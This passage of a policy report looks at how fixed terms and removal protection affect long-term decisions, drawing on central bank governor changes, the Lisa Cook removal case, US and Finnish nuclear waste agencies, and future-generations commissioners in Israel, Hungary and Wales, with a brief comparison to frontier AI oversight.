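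By this test, 50 of the 132 changes, or 38%, were political. The share was 48% in emerging markets and 13% in advanced economies, and in four emerging markets at least three-quarters of the changes were political. Governors who left in political changes had served 3.4 years on average, compared with 6.1 years for the others. If the chance of leaving were the same every year, a governor in the first group would have had about an 18% chance of lasting five years, and one in the second about 41%.

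Bolhuis and colleagues then followed each economy for two years after the announcement and compared it with countries that had no change of governor at the time. After an ordinary change, interest rates hardly moved. After a political change, short-term interest rates fell, growth picked up, and both actual and expected inflation rose. This pattern is close to what the theory of surprise inflation predicts, a gain now and a cost soon afterwards. Forecasters did not raise their expectations of long-term growth, so they saw no lasting benefit.

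The effect of a political change of governor depended on who took over. Bolhuis and colleagues call a governor orthodox if he or she uses conventional tools and keeps monetary policy separate from government finance. When a political change brought in an unorthodox governor, expectations of inflation five years ahead rose by about one percentage point over two years compared with similar countries. They did not change when the new governor was orthodox. Forecasters also expected governors who came in through political changes to fight inflation less. For a one-point rise in expected inflation, they predicted that these governors would raise interest rates by about 0.49 points and other governors by about 0.73.

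These estimates have wide margins of error, and the main labels rest on judgement. One weakness of the orthodox label is that the researchers assigned it using newspaper articles from the governor's whole term, so a governor may have looked unorthodox partly because inflation got out of control. Governments may also replace governors when they already plan looser policy or foresee trouble. Bolhuis and colleagues found no sign that inflation was already moving differently before the political changes, and forecasts of government budgets barely changed afterwards, so a spending spree probably does not explain the growth.

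Legal independence did not predict which countries replaced their governors for political reasons. Bolhuis and colleagues also cite a finding by Ioannidou and colleagues that political appointments became more common after reforms that gave central banks more operational freedom. Governments have more reason to care who runs a central bank when they can no longer give it orders.

Greater legal independence is still associated with lower inflation. In *Long run inflation*, Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli (2025) scored the independence that laws gave central banks in 155 countries from 1972 to 2023 on a scale from 0 to 1, and counted 348 reforms that increased independence and 95 that reduced it. They estimate that moving from the least independent quarter of the scale to the most independent would leave an advanced economy with annual inflation about 3.7 percentage points lower, and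 a developing country with inflation 10.3 points lower. Earlier studies mostly found larger effects in advanced economies.

They think earlier studies missed much of the effect because they looked at the short run. Inflation carries over from one year to the next, so a small first effect builds up:

long-run effect = first-year effect ÷ (1 − share carried over)

If a reform lowers inflation by half a point in its first year and 80% of any change carries over to the next year, the long-run fall is 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5 points. People also need years of experience to believe that the government will leave the bank alone, and they have more to learn where the bank started with little credibility.

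The estimate for developing countries calls for some caution. Average inflation in that group was 9.3% on the scaled measure that Athanasopoulos and colleagues use, so inflation could fall by 10.3 points only in countries that started well above the average. Governments also choose when to reform, and one that frees its central bank may be tackling inflation in other ways at the same time. A second method, meant to isolate reforms that countries made for reasons other than their own inflation, gave similar results.

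### The attempt to remove Lisa Cook

The Federal Reserve's removal protection had not been seriously tested until 2025. The law lets governors serve fourteen years "unless sooner removed for cause by the President", and no president had removed one since Congress created the bank in 1913, according to the South China Morning Post's *Supreme Court rejects Trump's bid to fire Fed governor Lisa Cook* (2026). On 25 August 2025 President Trump told Lisa Cook that he was removing her immediately, citing an allegation that she committed mortgage fraud in 2021, before she joined the board. Cook denies it and says that Trump wants to force the bank to cut interest rates. The seven governors hold a majority on the twelve-member committee that sets those rates.

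Cook sued, and a district court let her keep working while the case went on. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld that order by five votes to four. The majority held that courts can review a president's reasons for removing a governor, that a governor must have notice of the charges and a chance to answer them, and that the protection itself is constitutional (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors*, 2026). Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the government's arguments would "transform the Federal Reserve's for-cause protection into at-will employment" (quoted in Gibson Dunn, *Supreme Court Allows Federal Reserve Governor To Remain In Office*, 2026). On the same day the Court struck down similar protection for the heads of another agency.

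The Court did not decide what counts as cause. The government argued that any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence was enough, and Cook argued for a short list of serious failings in office. The majority thought the first definition too loose and the second too strict. It called for a "substantial threshold" that depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it bears on the governor's duties. Justice Clarence Thomas, in dissent, thought the law required only that the president have a reason.

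Because the ruling rested on procedure, Trump could try again to remove Cook. In August 2026 the White House told her that he was considering it, CBS News' *Trump mounts new effort to oust Lisa Cook from Fed board* reported. In October he set up a committee of inquiry, according to PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026). Its three members are his chief economic adviser, his choice for labour secretary and his appointee as head of the federal agency on employment discrimination. On 17 November Cook refused, through her lawyer, to attend the committee's hearing and called the committee a façade for a decision already made, ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reported. Officials have said they may go ahead without her and hold her absence against her. The hearing is due on 14 December 2026,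 according to Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won't Attend 'Unfair Hearing' in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026).

So far the protection has kept Cook in her post for more than fifteen months after the president tried to dismiss her. It has not spared her a long legal fight over conduct from before her appointment, and nobody can observe whether her case affects how other governors vote. The law's main weakness is that Congress did not define "cause". Congress could list the grounds for dismissal, as it has in other laws, but a determined government could still search an official's past for something on the list.

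### Where the comparison with rare catastrophes fails

Central banks offer the best evidence that protecting officials from politicians can change decisions about the future, but this evidence covers only the near future. In the IMF study, inflation began to rise about nine months after a political change that brought in an unorthodox governor. Most governors are still in office when the results of their decisions arrive. Independence works here mainly by removing the pull of the next election and letting a strict person take charge. This evidence doesn't show that a long term in office would make anyone care about a harm thirty years away.

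Inflation is also easy to observe. Statisticians publish it every month, and many governments and central banks have agreed on a target, often 2%. A government can therefore give the governor wide freedom and still judge the results. Under a 1989 law, New Zealand's governor signed an agreement with the finance minister on an inflation target and could be dismissed for missing it.

A body that guards against rare disasters has no such record to show. If its carelessness raised the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 2%, the chance of twenty years without one would fall only from 82% to 67%, so the body would probably still finish with a clean record. Rogoff's remedy is also harder to apply. A government can look up how a candidate for governor has voted on interest rates, but few candidates for a safety post have a history of decisions about catastrophes that anyone could score.

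Frontier AI oversight also has no equivalent of the 2% inflation target. Governments have not agreed how large a risk of catastrophe from frontier AI is acceptable, so an oversight body would have to decide this itself, and that decision is much harder to defend as a technical matter than the choice of an interest rate. Forecasters usually notice within months when a government replaces a strict central banker with a lax one. A government that replaced a strict safety regulator with a lax one might enjoy the same burst of growth and, in most years, see no harm.

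## Nuclear waste agencies in the United States and Finland

Spent nuclear fuel, the used uranium from power stations, stays dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years. Most countries that have it plan to bury it in a deep geological repository, a network of tunnels in stable rock with engineered barriers around the waste. The people who design a repository will never find out whether it contained the waste, whereas a central banker often stays in office long enough to see how a decision affected prices.

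The United States and Finland both committed to burying their nuclear waste in the early 1980s. On 22 October 2026 the Finnish government granted the world's first operating licence for a spent-fuel repository, according to *Historiallinen päätös* (2026), a statement by Posiva, the company that built it. The United States has no such repository and is not developing a site for one. American waste officials change often, and many people who worked with them partly blame this turnover for the lack of progress. But the two countries also differ in who runs the work, who controls the money, whether local people could refuse a repository, and how much waste there is.

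### The American cleanup office

The US Energy Department's Office of Environmental Management cleans up the places where the government made nuclear weapons, while a separate office in the department worked until 2010 on burying spent fuel from power stations. The cleanup office started in 1989 with 107 contaminated sites and had 15 left by March 2022. Some of the remaining work will last until at least 2070. The office received nearly $7 billion a year between 2016 and 2021, yet its estimate of the remaining cost rose from about $257 billion to $407 billion over the same period.

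The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reported in its audit *Nuclear Waste* (2022) that 16 people had led the office since 1989. They stayed one year and nine months on average, and the four who had served since January 2017 averaged one year and three months.

The auditors interviewed 17 current and former leaders of the office, other senior officials, regulators from the states with the largest sites and an organisation that represents nearby communities. Nearly all of them thought that leaders' short tenures had caused problems. One local stakeholder recalled a leader who made a cleanup commitment at a site and left shortly afterwards, which damaged the department's credibility there. Another stakeholder no longer paid attention to whoever held the top job and took problems to lower-ranking staff.

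Interviewees also described programmes that one leader started and the next paused, reworked or dropped. New leaders needed between six months and a few years to learn the job, so someone who stayed 21 months spent at least a quarter of that time learning. One senior official said that many leaders brought in new ways of managing contracts, but that none of these methods lasted long enough to judge whether they worked.

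Between five and eight interviewees, on GAO's scale, complained that leaders who expected to leave soon looked for quick achievements. One leader said that predecessors had signed cleanup agreements that solved an immediate problem but left long-term obligations that the office has found hard to manage. Of the three complaints, this one bears most directly on distant risks but has the least support, since nine to fifteen interviewees raised each of the other two. All of this evidence is testimony, and GAO did not compare the results of longer-serving and shorter-serving leaders. Former leaders also have a reason to blame their short time in the job instead of their own decisions.

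The recent fall in tenure partly reflects when GAO did its count. ExchangeMonitor's *Ike White selected for DOE alumni association board* (2026) reports that William (Ike) White led the office for five years, but he was still there during the audit, which recorded no more than two years and ten months for any of the four recent leaders. Counting his full tenure raises their average to about one year and nine months, the same as the long-run figure. White kept the job when the presidency passed from Donald Trump to Joe Biden, although no law gave him a fixed term. Rapid turnover resumed after he left. Dae Chung became acting head in March 2025, and Roger Jarrell replaced Chung in April, according to Nuclear News' *Roger Jarrell named DOE-EM deputy assistant secretary* (2025).

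### What a fixed term can promise

GAO asked Congress to consider setting a fixed term by law for the head of the cleanup office. It did not specify a length, but pointed to its earlier proposal of at least five to seven years for senior managers at agencies with long-term problems. Several interviewees thought a term would keep leaders in the job longer. Some expected that people would accept the post with a firmer intention to stay, and that a term would shield them from political pressure. Local groups, regulators and members of Congress want different things from the office, and at any time at least one of them strongly disapproves of its leader.

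GAO's evidence that fixed terms lengthen stays comes from *Appointee Confirmation and Tenure* (Dull, Roberts and colleagues, 2012), which covers 2,300 presidential appointees whom the Senate confirmed between 1989 and 2009. Appointees with fixed terms stayed longer on average, even after accounting for differences between posts, such as whether the holder ran an agency or needed technical knowledge. Appointees tended to leave sooner when congressional committees were hostile in their oversight or when political appointees made up a large share of an agency's managers.

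This is weaker support for GAO's proposal than it first appears. Congress chose which posts should have terms, and may have chosen ones whose holders would have stayed anyway. Dull and colleagues also count fixed-term posts as insulated from removal, along with inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside agencies. But the president can dismiss many officials with fixed terms at any time and for any reason. GAO concedes in a footnote that a term of this kind only creates an expectation, which may make a president hesitate but can't stop a dismissal.

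The expectation would come under strain at least once in every term of the length GAO had in mind, because any term of five years or more includes a presidential inauguration, when a new president is most likely to want different people. Some interviewees saw this as a drawback of terms in general, since a leader chosen by the previous president may struggle to win the new administration's trust. The department's deputy secretary suggested instead giving the job to a senior career official who would stay long enough.

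GAO reports that by February 2026 Congress had passed neither a fixed term nor GAO's other proposal, a new under secretary responsible only for nuclear waste and cleanup.

### Yucca Mountain

The Office of Civilian Radioactive Waste Management was responsible for the repository for spent fuel. The president appointed its director, subject to Senate confirmation. The office worked mainly on Yucca Mountain, a site in the Nevada desert about 80 miles from Las Vegas. The Department of Energy began studying the site in 1978, and in 1987 Congress ordered it to study no others. The repository was due to take its first waste on 31 January 1998, but Congress did not approve the site until 2002, over Nevada's objection.

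Margaret Chu, who had run the project for three years, resigned in February 2005. Four days earlier, the administration had released a reduced budget for the project, and Chu had admitted that its opening would be delayed by at least two years. Within six months the project had lost five key managers, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Yucca plan slowed by recent departure of key managers* (2005). Thomas Allen, a management professor at MIT, said a complex project has to rebuild the knowledge such people take with them. John Garrick, who chaired the board of scientists that reviewed the project, thought the departures might slow it but would probably not be catastrophic, and that new leaders might bring new energy.

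Ward Sproat led the office from June 2006 until George W. Bush left the presidency in January 2009. In that time, the office filed the construction licence application, for which the department had been missing deadlines, and Sproat spent more than a year preparing a career official, Christopher Kouts, to succeed him. In an interview with Nuclear News (2009), Sproat said he saw no interest in Congress in repealing the law behind the project. But Congress had already cut the project's budget from $494 million to $390 million for 2008. In 2010 it stopped the funding and the department closed the office, as Barrett, Macfarlane and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Path Forward for Nuclear Waste in the U.S.* Continuity at the top was not enough to save the project, since even a director with a fifteen-year term and full removal protection would have had no money to spend.

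Under its contracts with the power companies, the Energy Department was to start collecting their spent fuel in 1998. It never did, and the companies sued for the cost of storing the fuel themselves. The government has paid them more than $12 billion, and auditors expect it to pay about $40 billion more. The money comes from a Justice Department fund for legal judgments, so another year of delay does not reduce the Energy Department's own budget.

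### Two boards that lost their members

Congress also created two small boards of experts to watch the Energy Department's nuclear work. In 2025 each of them shrank to one member.

The Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board, which Garrick once chaired, judges the science behind the department's plans for spent fuel. It has eleven part-time seats with four-year terms. The president must choose members from a list from the National Academy of Sciences, and they may stay after their terms end until replaced, according to Nuclear Newswire's *Independent nuclear waste board members asked to resign* (2025). The law that created the board does not limit the president's grounds for dismissing members.

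On 21 January 2025 the White House told every member of the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board except the chair, Peter Swift, to resign within two days or lose their position. Some stayed on. In March the board urged Congress and the energy secretary to create "a workable pathway" to a repository (Radwaste Solutions, *NWTRB asks DOE, Congress to take action on geologic repository*, 2025). On 16 July the White House dismissed by email all the remaining members except Swift, but left the board its staff and funding. *Trump axes nuclear waste oversight panel* (Camacho, 2025) lists the seven who were dismissed, four of whom had served ten months of a four-year term.

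The letter can't have prompted the dismissals, since the White House had asked for the resignations two months before the board sent it. Camacho and Doyle (2025) reported in *Trump dismantled the nuclear waste oversight panel. Now what?* that Swift saw the removals as part of a wider effort to shrink the government, not as a sign of indifference to nuclear waste. Swift was still chairing the board's meetings in June 2026, according to ExchangeMonitor (2026).

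Vacancies disabled the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at the sites where the department makes and maintains nuclear weapons, without any dismissals. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them. The board lost its quorum, the minimum number of members needed for formal decisions, when its chair, Joyce Connery, retired in January 2025. Thomas Summers finished his second term in October, leaving Patricia Lee as the only member, with a term that runs until October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025).

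Summers probably could not have stayed on, because a defence law for the 2020 fiscal year bars most members from serving past the end of their terms (GAO, *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, 2025). By October 2025, President Trump had not nominated anyone to the board in his second term (ExchangeMonitor, *Morning Briefing*, 2025). The board still had only one member in August 2026, according to *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), an article on the campaigning site nuclear-news. The article blames administrations of both parties for the empty seats.

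The rules about expired terms therefore matter as much as the length of the terms. Members of the review board stay until someone replaces them, so a president has to dismiss them to empty the board. Safety board members leave when their terms end, so a president can empty that board by not appointing replacements, which attracts less attention and needs no justification. Staggered terms slow this down but don't prevent it.

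Without a quorum the safety board can't issue formal recommendations or hold hearings. Its staff still inspect the sites, and before leaving, Summers gave them the power to demand reports from the department. The board's officials told GAO (2025) that the department might take their letters less seriously without a full board. In October 2025 the board criticised the department for putting new production capacity at the Los Alamos plutonium plant ahead of safety work, including fire protection for use after an earthquake, which had been delayed (Shetty, 2025, *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*). In the summer of 2026 the board's chair told Congress that the board could not get unredacted reports, schedules of highly hazardous activities or operational databases (Neugeboren, 2026, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*). It is impossible to tell whether a full board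 would have got them.

### Finland's repository

Posiva, the Finnish company with the licence, belongs to TVO and Fortum, the two power companies whose reactors produce the waste. They set it up in 1995. Finnish law makes each producer responsible for disposing of its own spent fuel and paying for it. A 1994 amendment stopped Fortum's predecessor from sending fuel to Russia.

The money is held in the State Nuclear Waste Management Fund, which Finland created in 1988 and keeps outside the state budget. The authorities regularly estimate the cost of dealing with all existing waste, and the companies must pay in enough to cover that cost. If both companies went bankrupt, the state could use the fund to finish the work. As the companies complete parts of the work, the estimate falls and they get money back, so they have a reason not to delay. They have also been able to borrow much of the fund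 if they provide collateral.

Finland made its decisions in stages. In 1983 the government set a timetable that called for a site by 2000 and the first burials around 2020. The companies narrowed the search to four candidate sites and investigated each. In 2000 the council of Eurajoki, the municipality where TVO's Olkiluoto reactors stand, voted 20 to 7 to accept the repository, which it had the legal power to refuse. Parliament endorsed the choice in 2001 by 159 votes to 3. Tunnelling began in 2004, and the government granted a construction licence in 2015. At each stage politicians could approve the next step without vouching for the whole project, and the safety case was reviewed again before the next commitment.

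Posiva's licence came about two and a half years later than the company had requested, and ministers did not force the regulator to finish its final review sooner. Posiva applied in December 2021 for a licence to run from March 2024. The ministry first asked STUK, the Finnish nuclear safety regulator, for an opinion by the end of 2023, then extended the deadline in stages until the end of June 2026. STUK published a favourable assessment on 4 August 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026).

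Posiva may bury up to 6,500 tonnes of fuel in about 3,300 canisters. It expects to bury no more than 60 canisters a year and to continue into the 2120s. It can't start until STUK has inspected the plant, and Posiva has given no starting date. Within ten years it must submit an updated case for the repository's long-term safety.

Posiva has had at least five presidents since 1995, so their average tenure can't be much more than six years. At STUK, Jukka Laaksonen was director general from 1997 to 2012. His successor, Tero Varjoranta, left after about a year for the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Petteri Tiippana took over in 2013. Most of these tenures are long by the standards of the American cleanup office, but nobody led either organisation from the choice of the site to the operating licence.

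### Why Finland got further

Barrett and Macfarlane's group of eleven American waste specialists blames the American failure on "ever-changing leadership and uncertain funding". Its members come from industry, government, public interest groups, universities, states, tribes and local communities. Based on what other countries have done, the group recommends moving disposal from the Energy Department to a new corporation led by the reactor owners. The table adds the American case for comparison.

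| Country | Who runs disposal | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | Company that the reactor owners own | Operating licence in 2026 |
| Sweden | Company that the reactor owners own | Site chosen in 2009, construction since January 2025 |
| Canada | Non-profit that the reactor owners and the national laboratory set up | Site chosen in 2024 |
| Switzerland | Cooperative of the reactor owners and the federal government | Site chosen in 2022, final decision due by 2031 |
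| France | State agency | Site chosen, not yet open |
| United States | Energy Department | No active site |

Tenure explains little of this pattern by itself, because the waste will outlast everyone who works on it. Longer tenure does help people finish reviews they started and keep promises they made to a town. It probably matters most where an institution gives the person in charge wide discretion. For example, the head of the American cleanup office can sign an agreement that binds successors for decades. Finland's timetable, fund and owners stayed in place when a president of Posiva left, whereas in the United States the director, the budget and the choice of site could all change after an election.

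France weakens the case that ownership by the polluter explains success, because a state agency there that works only on radioactive waste has also made progress. A RAND Corporation study cited by Barrett and colleagues concluded that several models could work if the body had enough authority and money. The group also drew its lessons from countries that had already chosen sites, so it could not tell whether the same model had failed elsewhere. In Japan, the electricity companies set up a disposal organisation in 2000. It collects a levy and considers only places willing to be studied, but 25 years later it had still not chosen a site.

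Sweden's experience suggests that Finland's progress was not simply due to an easier problem. The Swedish company, SKB, has to dispose of about 12,000 tonnes of spent fuel, nearly twice as much as Posiva. It applied to build in 2011 and waited until 2022 for approval, through several changes of government, and construction still went ahead. But Sweden and Finland have too much in common to show which shared features mattered. In Sweden, too, the reactor owners own the disposal company, a separate fund holds the money, and the host municipality could have refused the project. The two projects are also not independent, because Posiva uses the burial method that SKB developed, with copper canisters surrounded by clay in granite.

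The size of its waste problem does put the United States at a disadvantage. It has about 100,000 tonnes of spent fuel from its power stations, spread over more than 76 sites, as well as waste from weapons, so more places and people can object. But the larger problem also brought in more money, and the Yucca Mountain project stopped because of politics and funding before construction of the repository began, not because of the scale of the engineering.

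Money is a more convincing explanation. American electricity customers paid a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour of nuclear power into a Nuclear Waste Fund that now holds more than $50 billion. The Energy Department can spend only what Congress votes to release each year. Under federal budget rules, the fund's income makes the deficit look smaller and spending on a repository makes it look larger, so each Congress has a reason to leave the money alone and let a later one deal with the waste. Power companies stopped paying into the fund after a 2013 court ruling. Barrett and colleagues want the fund's interest, about $1.8 billion a year, to go to the new corporation without a vote. That amount is more than four times what Congress gave Yucca Mountain in 2008.

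Local consent also separates Nevada from Eurajoki. Congress picked Nevada in 1987 against the state's will, and Nevada fought the project for decades. Eurajoki could say no, already had reactors and expected jobs and tax revenue. The Energy Department has opened a deep repository where local leaders campaigned for one. Since 1999 it has buried plutonium-contaminated waste from the weapons programme in a salt bed near Carlsbad, New Mexico. The department's cleanup office oversees the site, with the same turnover at the top. However, the Carlsbad waste is easier to handle than spent fuel, and a ruptured drum closed the repository for nearly three years from 2014.

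Canada comes closest to a before-and-after test. Its earlier programme, led by a state-owned company, ended without a site after a review panel reported in 1998 that the public did not support it. A 2002 law gave the work to a non-profit body set up by the waste producers, which promised to build only where communities were willing. It chose a site 22 years later. Because Canada changed the owner, the funding and the approach to consent at the same time, their effects can't be separated. The case does suggest that institutions can recover from a failed start, and that even a well-designed one needs decades to choose a site.

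Finland's arrangement gives the owners good reasons to finish the repository, but weaker reasons to care whether it leaks in the distant future. DuPont could gamble that it would never have to pay for the PFOA in its neighbours' water, but TVO and Fortum can't avoid the cost of disposal because the fund already holds the money. However, responsibility for the waste passes to the state once the repository closes, so a leak in the year 3000 would cost their shareholders nothing. Concern for people that far in the future has to come from the law and from STUK, so the regulator's freedom to take more than four years over its review is very important.

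An owner-led American corporation would need an equally independent check. Barrett and colleagues would keep the federal nuclear regulator in charge of licensing but abolish the review board, on which Lake Barrett sat until 2025. They would replace it with an advisory committee whose members serve three-year terms and can be reappointed once. The group could not agree on who should appoint the committee. Some thought the corporation's board should, while others feared that the reactor owners would fill it with friends or even their own employees.

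## Commissioners for future generations in Israel, Hungary and Wales

Finland relies on its nuclear regulator to protect people who will live long after its repository closes. Israel, Hungary and Wales have each created an official whose whole job is to speak for people not yet born. These officials' terms ran from five to seven years, too short to see the distant results of a decision. The laws therefore depend on choosing people who care about what happens after they leave office (a high c in the simple model of time horizons).

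The table describes each office as its founders designed it. The Hungarian column applies only until the end of 2011.

| | Israel | Hungary | Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding law | 2001 amendment to the Knesset Law | 2007 amendment to the 1993 ombudsman law | Well-being of Future Generations Act 2015 |
| Term | Five years | Six years, renewable once | Seven years |
| Who chooses the holder | A parliamentary committee, then the Speaker appoints | The president proposes and Parliament elects by two-thirds | Ministers, after consulting a parliamentary committee |
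| Main powers | Comment on bills, delay them and propose new ones | Investigate complaints and comment on bills | Advise and review public bodies |
| Outcome | Nobody succeeded the first commissioner | Became a deputy's post in 2012 | Still in place |

### Israel

Israel's only commissioner was Shlomo Shoham, a judge who had been legal adviser to a committee of the Knesset, the Israeli parliament. The Knesset's paper on the commission describes its aim as adding "a dimension of the future" to the country's laws. The commission's remit included the environment, natural resources, science and the national budget.

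The commissioner's strongest power was probably the power to delay bills. A government often needs to pass a budget or a reform by a certain date, so even a short delay could cause it problems. The World Future Council, a foundation that promotes such offices, has argued that the commission held an informal veto over law-making, according to NCSDs' *National Commission for Future Generations (2001-2006) (NCFG)*, a profile of the body.

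The Knesset let the commission lapse when Shoham's term ended in 2006. It did so because members disliked the commission's cost and felt it had too much authority to interfere in their work, according to research by Teschner quoted by FDSD, a British foundation that studies democracy and sustainable development. One member complained that the commission did not separate presenting facts from deciding what was morally good, "depriving us of our role".

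It is hard to trace any particular law to the commission, because if a ministry softened a bill to avoid a delay, the final text would not show why. The members' annoyance is weak evidence that the commission had some effect on them, since politicians also resent offices that cost money and achieve little.

### Hungary

The campaign group Védegylet (Protect the Future) lobbied for Hungary's office, with support from the president, László Sólyom. Parliament elected the first Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations, Sándor Fülöp, in May 2008. By December he had a staff of about 40, according to Converge, a research project on sustainability.

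On paper, Fülöp's position was very secure. The commissioner answered only to Parliament and had the same legal immunity as its members. Electing a commissioner took a two-thirds vote in Parliament, which should have forced the parties to agree on a candidate. But in 2010 an alliance led by the Fidesz party won two-thirds of the seats by itself, and it then wrote a new constitution. From 1 January 2012 a new law merged the ombudsmen, officials who investigate complaints against the state, into one office under a Commissioner for Fundamental Rights. The ombudsman for future generations became one of that commissioner's deputies.

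The deputy may still use the title "Ombudsman for Future Generations" but can no longer start a case alone. Under *Act CXI of 2011* on the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights, the deputy can propose that the commissioner open an investigation or go to the Constitutional Court. The commissioner must then do so or explain the refusal in the annual report to Parliament. The commissioner, whom the deputy has to persuade, also nominates the deputy. Marcel Szabó took the post in October 2012, about a year and a half before Fülöp's original term would have ended. He had advised Fülöp's office but came from a post in the justice ministry.

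The reform replaced the whole ombudsman system, so it is unclear whether anything Fülöp did provoked it. It also cut short the term of the data protection commissioner. EU law requires data protection authorities to be independent, and in April 2014, more than two years after the old data protection office was abolished, the European Court of Justice ruled that Hungary had broken that law. No EU rule protected an ombudsman for future generations.

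Krajnyák (2023), in *The Role and Activity of the Deputy Commissioner for Fundamental Rights*, finds that the deputy commissioner still influences environmental protection in Hungary. The size of that influence is difficult to judge because any case the deputy proposes goes forward in the commissioner's name, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the commissioner would have acted anyway.

### Wales and the M4 relief road

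The *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* requires public bodies, including councils, health boards and the Welsh Government, to work towards seven long-term goals and to balance present needs against future ones. The commissioner's job is to promote this way of working. Ministers can dismiss the commissioner only if they are satisfied that the commissioner is unfit, or unable or unwilling to do the job. The rules for the post don't cover reappointment. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, left in January 2023 after a single term, and her successor, Derek Walker, will serve until 2030.

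Howe's best-known intervention concerned a 14-mile motorway around Newport, which the Welsh Government wanted to build to relieve congestion on the M4. It would have cost about £1.4 billion and cut through four protected wildlife sites on the Gwent Levels. Howe raised concerns with the responsible minister in June 2016. In February 2017 she submitted her *Proof of evidence* to the public inquiry, arguing that the road was not in the interests of future generations. In September she sent the inspector a further letter on how to interpret the Act.

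The government that had appointed Howe and paid for her office told the inquiry that her suggestions of a conflict between the road and the Act were "wholly unwarranted" (Clark, 2018, *Future Generations chief under fire for M4 relief road criticism*). Howe stayed in post for almost five more years. Her fixed term seems to have let her publicly oppose a project that ministers wanted without losing her position.

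The inspector backed the road, but on 4 June 2019 the first minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected it. The cabinet had decided in April that it was unaffordable, according to BBC News (2019). In his decision letter, quoted in Highways Magazine's *M4 relief road plans dropped*, Drakeford wrote that the Welsh Government would not fund it. That alone would have ended the project, but he added that he would have refused the road even if it had been affordable, because he gave the environmental harm more weight than the inspector did (Senedd Research, *Black route blocked*, 2019).

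Howe called the decision brave, but she can take credit for only a small part of it. Many other objectors also raised the environmental case. Slides by Smyth, a legal scholar at Cardiff University who studied the inquiry, list the Gwent Wildlife Trust and the official environmental agency among the main ones. Wales had also changed its first minister in December 2018, between the end of the inquiry and the decision. Howe had not won the legal argument either. Clark (2019), in *M4 decision reveals tensions over Future Generations Act*, reports that later that June she was arranging a meeting with the government about their "fundamental differences" over the Act. Her evidence may have made it easier for Drakeford to overrule the inspector, but the road would probably have failed anyway.

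The argument has since resumed. Labour lost power in the May 2026 election, and in June the new government ruled out the old route. But in October it announced an 18-month study of road improvements for the same stretch of the M4 (Nation.Cymru, *Third Menai crossing plans revived as ministers announce study*, 2026). Walker urged ministers not to "take Wales backwards" (Price, *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans*, 2026). Two weeks later Labour called for a relief road, although its own government had cancelled the earlier one (Groves, *Welsh Labour criticised over calls for M4 relief road after axing plans*, 2026).

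### What reporting duties can change

Few Welsh decisions reach a public inquiry. The Act works mostly through routine duties, which require public bodies to set objectives for the seven goals and publish a progress report every year. The commissioner can also formally review a public body under section 20. The body must take part and respond to the recommendations, but need not follow them. Howe carried out two of these reviews, and a third, *Project Ynni*, followed in 2026. Walker has called for a pause on all AI data centres in Wales, but has no power to impose one.

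Supporters think an office without binding powers can still change behaviour. Officials who must explain in public how a plan will affect people in 2050 may consider those people while they can still alter the plan. They may also be franker with an adviser than with a regulator who could punish them. Howe said the mere threat of a section 20 review had sometimes led to action.

The Welsh commissioner's 2025 report made 50 recommendations, and 50 public bodies, 89% of those covered by the Act, responded. They have adopted 22% of the recommendations and accepted another 30%, according to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Cymru Can* (2026). All 13 public services boards, which bring together the main public bodies in an area, are now working on climate risk assessments, compared with half before the report. The commissioner's office compiled these figures itself, and some bodies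 may have accepted recommendations to do what they already planned.

Outside assessments are less favourable. *Fit for the Future?* (March 2026), a review by the Equality and Social Justice Committee of the Senedd, the Welsh Parliament, found mixed progress. Public bodies were generally meeting their planning and reporting duties, but the association of Welsh councils told the committee that people often ignored the reports. One council complained that preparing its local assessment and plan took nearly half of each five-year cycle. Climate Cymru, a campaign network, thought the Act often led to box-ticking or greenwashing. Several witnesses pointed out that nobody had successfully used the Act to challenge a public body's decision.

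The auditor general for Wales, who examines how public bodies apply the Act, also concluded in 2025 that it was changing conversations and some day-to-day decisions but not producing the system-wide change that lawmakers intended. Walker told the committee that Wales was not on track to meet the seven goals. Howe and other witnesses acknowledged that it is hard to show that the Act caused any particular decision. On this evidence, public bodies reliably publish the reports they are required to, but the duty to report only sometimes changes what they do.

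### Protecting the person and protecting the office

A fixed term prevents a minister from dismissing an awkward commissioner, but it doesn't prevent a later parliament from changing the law or failing to choose a successor. Israel's commissioner served his full term, but the office ended with it. Hungary's office lost its independence during Fülöp's term, although the two-thirds rule that protected him should also have made that change difficult. The American nuclear waste review board, by contrast, lost almost all its members but kept its staff and budget.

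In Wales, the commissioner's weak point is funding. Ministers decide how much to pay towards the commissioner's costs, must approve staff numbers and pay, and can change the office's budget estimate before the Senedd sees it. The economist Calvin Jones told the Senedd committee that the office received £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion. The office used to save money in some years to pay for section 20 reviews in others, but a change in accounting rules has stopped it from holding reserves. A commissioner with a secure seven-year term could therefore be unable to afford a section 20 review, the office's strongest power.

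This dependence may also make commissioners who care strongly about the future more cautious in what they say. Ministers have few grounds for dismissing a commissioner, so one who cared only about the present job could criticise them freely. But a commissioner who wanted the office to last would have to consider next year's budget and whom ministers might appoint next.

### Power and survival

Two researchers, Suzanna Nesom and Eleanor MacKillop, cited Israel to the Senedd committee as a warning against making commissioners too powerful. For example, suppose a strong office improves four decisions a year but has a 20% chance of abolition each year, while a weak one improves one decision a year and has a 4% chance. On average, the strong office would last five years and improve 20 decisions, while the weak one would last 25 years and improve 25.

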